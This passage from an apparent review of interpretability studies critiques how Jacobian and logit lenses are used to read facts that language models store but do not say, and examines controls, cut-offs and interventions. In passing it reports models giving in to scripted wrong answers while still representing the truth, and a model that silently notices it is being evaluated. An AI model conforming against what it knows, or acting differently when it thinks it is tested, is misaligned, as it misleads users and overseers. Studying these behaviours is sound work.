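The 11 corrections are good evidence that the model's weights store those facts, since the prompts contained only the false name. They are weaker evidence that the lens had read the hidden states correctly. Removing a token's direction mostly stops the model from saying that token. When the researchers removed the true answer's direction on 116 prompts that the model had answered correctly, the true name disappeared from 99 of the answers. One answer said that an Italian artist "named Italian painter" had painted the *Mona Lisa*. A model that can no longer say "London" has to say something else, and it may retrieve "Paris" only then. Davide and Collovà could have tested this by blocking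 the false name on the four errors where the lens found no true answer. If that had corrected those errors just as often, the lens's reading would not have helped predict which errors could be corrected.

The paper concludes from the probe's zero that information can be easy to decode and still have no control over the answer. That may well be true, and earlier experiments with probes point the same way, but this was a poor test of it. The probe's direction separates false premises from true ones. If the model uses that direction to notice mistakes, removing it should make the model accept more falsehoods, not restore the truth. A better test would have been to remove the direction on prompts where Minerva does correct the falsehood and see whether it stopped, or to strengthen it on the 25 errors. The researchers also removed it only in layers 19 to 29, where the probe was least accurate,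 and left layer 10 alone.

### Rival painters in the top ten

One of the presupposed questions was "Who painted Caravaggio's *Mona Lisa*?" About a sixth of the way through the network, the Jacobian lens already showed several competing painters, while the logit lens showed nothing related. Davide and Collovà present this as an advantage of the Jacobian lens, but it also suggests how the lens could overreport. A prompt about a painting by an Italian artist may bring up a group of famous painters, probably including Leonardo, whether or not the model has linked him to this painting.

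The true answers first reached the top ten at a median depth of 16%. That is early for the model to have settled on an answer, and well inside the layers where Gurnee and colleagues found mostly noise in Claude.

Gurnee and colleagues' own experiments show that association can make words rank highly in the lens even when the model hasn't read them. After Claude had read the single word "shark", the lens showed "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". With lists of 80 related words, nearly all 80 ranked in the top 25 after the first few items, including words that the model hadn't read yet. Gurnee and colleagues counted a word if it ranked high enough at any layer in the range, which is how the Minerva study counted true answers. They conclude that the model was representing the category through its members rather than remembering each item. Some association follows from the definition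 of the lens. Text that mentions sharks is more likely to mention the ocean later, so the lens may well rank "ocean" highly when the model's state represents a shark.

The ten-token cut-off also affects the results. The true answer ranked first in five of the 29 errors, in the top five in 20 and in the top ten in 25. Widening the list to 25 tokens added none. The logit lens's four extra misses depend entirely on the cut-off, although Davide and Collovà describe their findings as unaffected by any cut-off between 5 and 25. In those four cases, the true token ranked 8th or 9th with the Jacobian lens and between 17th and 21st with the logit lens, so the logit lens would also have found them with a cut-off of 25.

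A better test would compare the true answer with a rival as closely connected to the subject, such as Raphael for the *Mona Lisa* or Lyon for the capital of France. If the rivals reached the top ten in 20 of the 29 cases, most of the lens's 25 detections could be due to association. If they did so in only two cases, the result would be strong evidence against that explanation.

The test should also include facts that the model doesn't store. Minerva seems to store nearly all of these 25, so a lens that always displayed the right name would almost never be wrong about what is in the weights, however it produced the name.

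### A control name in every prompt

A later study with a different set-up does include a control name. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, asked models questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família is located. After a model answered correctly, three scripted participants all gave a wrong answer, such as Rome, and the model answered again. The researchers wanted to know whether models that gave in and said "Rome" still represented Spain, which nobody had mentioned.

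They measured how often the intermediate step ranked among the top 100 tokens, averaged this over a range of layers, and subtracted the same figure for a control. The control was the intermediate step of another fact of the same kind. If the intermediate step was a country, for example, the control was another country. They fixed the layers and hypotheses for each model before collecting its test data.

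| Model | Jacobian lens, top 100 | Logit lens, top 100 | Jacobian lens, top 10 | Jacobian lens, top 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.21 |

In three of the four models, the true intermediate step clearly beat the control in the top 100, so the result can't be explained just by the question being about countries or cities. With the Minerva study's cut-off of ten, almost none of this effect would show. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Ni and Zou averaged over layers and the Minerva study took the best one, but a cut-off that seems lenient for one task can hide the whole effect on another. Without a control, a longer list can only make a lens look better. With the control, the figure for Qwen3.5 4B falls from 0.85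 to 0.70 when the list grows to 500 tokens, presumably because the control name gets into the longer list more often.

The Jacobian lens's lead over the logit lens again depended partly on the cut-off. When Ni and Zou compared the ranks of the true step and the control directly, the two lenses did about equally well on Qwen3.6 27B, and the logit lens was slightly better on Gemma.

A model that has just answered "Madrid" might represent Spain only because of that word. Ni and Zou therefore replaced the model's first answer with a note that it had submitted one. The scores were then 0.43, 0.29, 0.37 and 0.25, so all four models could work out the intermediate step from the question alone. Llama scored much higher than when its answer was visible.

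Ni and Zou found a gap in their own control. The lens also seemed to detect the intermediate step behind the wrong answer, such as a particular city when the participants had named a country. But a country doesn't determine which of its cities is meant. The city may have scored higher than the control city only because it lies in the named country, while the control city usually doesn't. When the wrong answer was a capital, which does determine the country, the effect was close to zero, but only one model had such cases, and it had just 14. Ni and Zou therefore don't claim that the models inferred anything from the wrong answer. A second city in the same country would have been a stricter control, just as Raphael would be for Leonardo.

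Ni and Zou also used a control name in their intervention, but they added the direction for the true intermediate step instead of removing the false answer's direction. In Qwen3.5 4B, this restored the original answer in 41% of trials, compared with 8% for the control name. In Qwen3.6 27B, the figures were 19% and 9%, and their confidence intervals meet. Ni and Zou chose the best strength after seeing the results, so these numbers are probably a little high. The method didn't work in Gemma or Llama, although the lens could read the true step in Gemma about as well as in the larger Qwen model.

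The researchers could conclude very little from low scores. In an earlier version of the study, models answered multiple-choice questions after a coordinator told them which letter to report. The researchers knew that each model's own answer differed from the assigned letter, but their readout ranked that answer first in none of 1,000 cases. In the later version, the true intermediate step scored between 0 and 0.25 when models had to state a given answer, compared with 0.48 to 0.79 when they answered alone. A model that has been told what to say may never work out the answer to the question.

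### Giving a lens the probe's question

A lens can also be used to look for false premises, which would make the comparison with a probe fairer. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reads Qwen3-8B with a Jacobian lens and counts how many of the top ten tokens are words for falsehood. The list has 15 English words, such as "untrue" and "mistaken", and 35 Chinese ones, which the researchers took from the model's reasoning. They average the count over the response, which gives each layer a score that could be compared between true and false premises. On the Minerva prompts, this score could be used to test for the same thing as the probe, and its false-alarm rate could be measured on the 20 true premises.

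The result would depend on the list of words. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a Jacobian lens to predict when a model would write a particular marker, and scored the predictions by AUC. With Anthropic's method of reading the lens, the median AUC over four benchmarks was 0.531, barely above chance. A score based on a longer list of words reached 0.717. The study shows that researchers can measure a lens's errors the same way as a probe's, but it was about whether models notice that they are being tested, so it doesn't show how well either list would do on facts.

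The Jacobian lens may also show some words regardless of the prompt. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* used it to compare the weights of two models and found that it raised the same unrelated tokens at many layers. A newer version, the J++-lens, reduces such noise by averaging the Jacobians separately for groups of similar hidden states and weighting the groups. But researchers choose the group weights so that the lens finds the known intermediate steps in a set of labelled questions. Because these labels influence what the lens shows, anyone who uses it to look for stored facts should test it on questions not used in the fitting.
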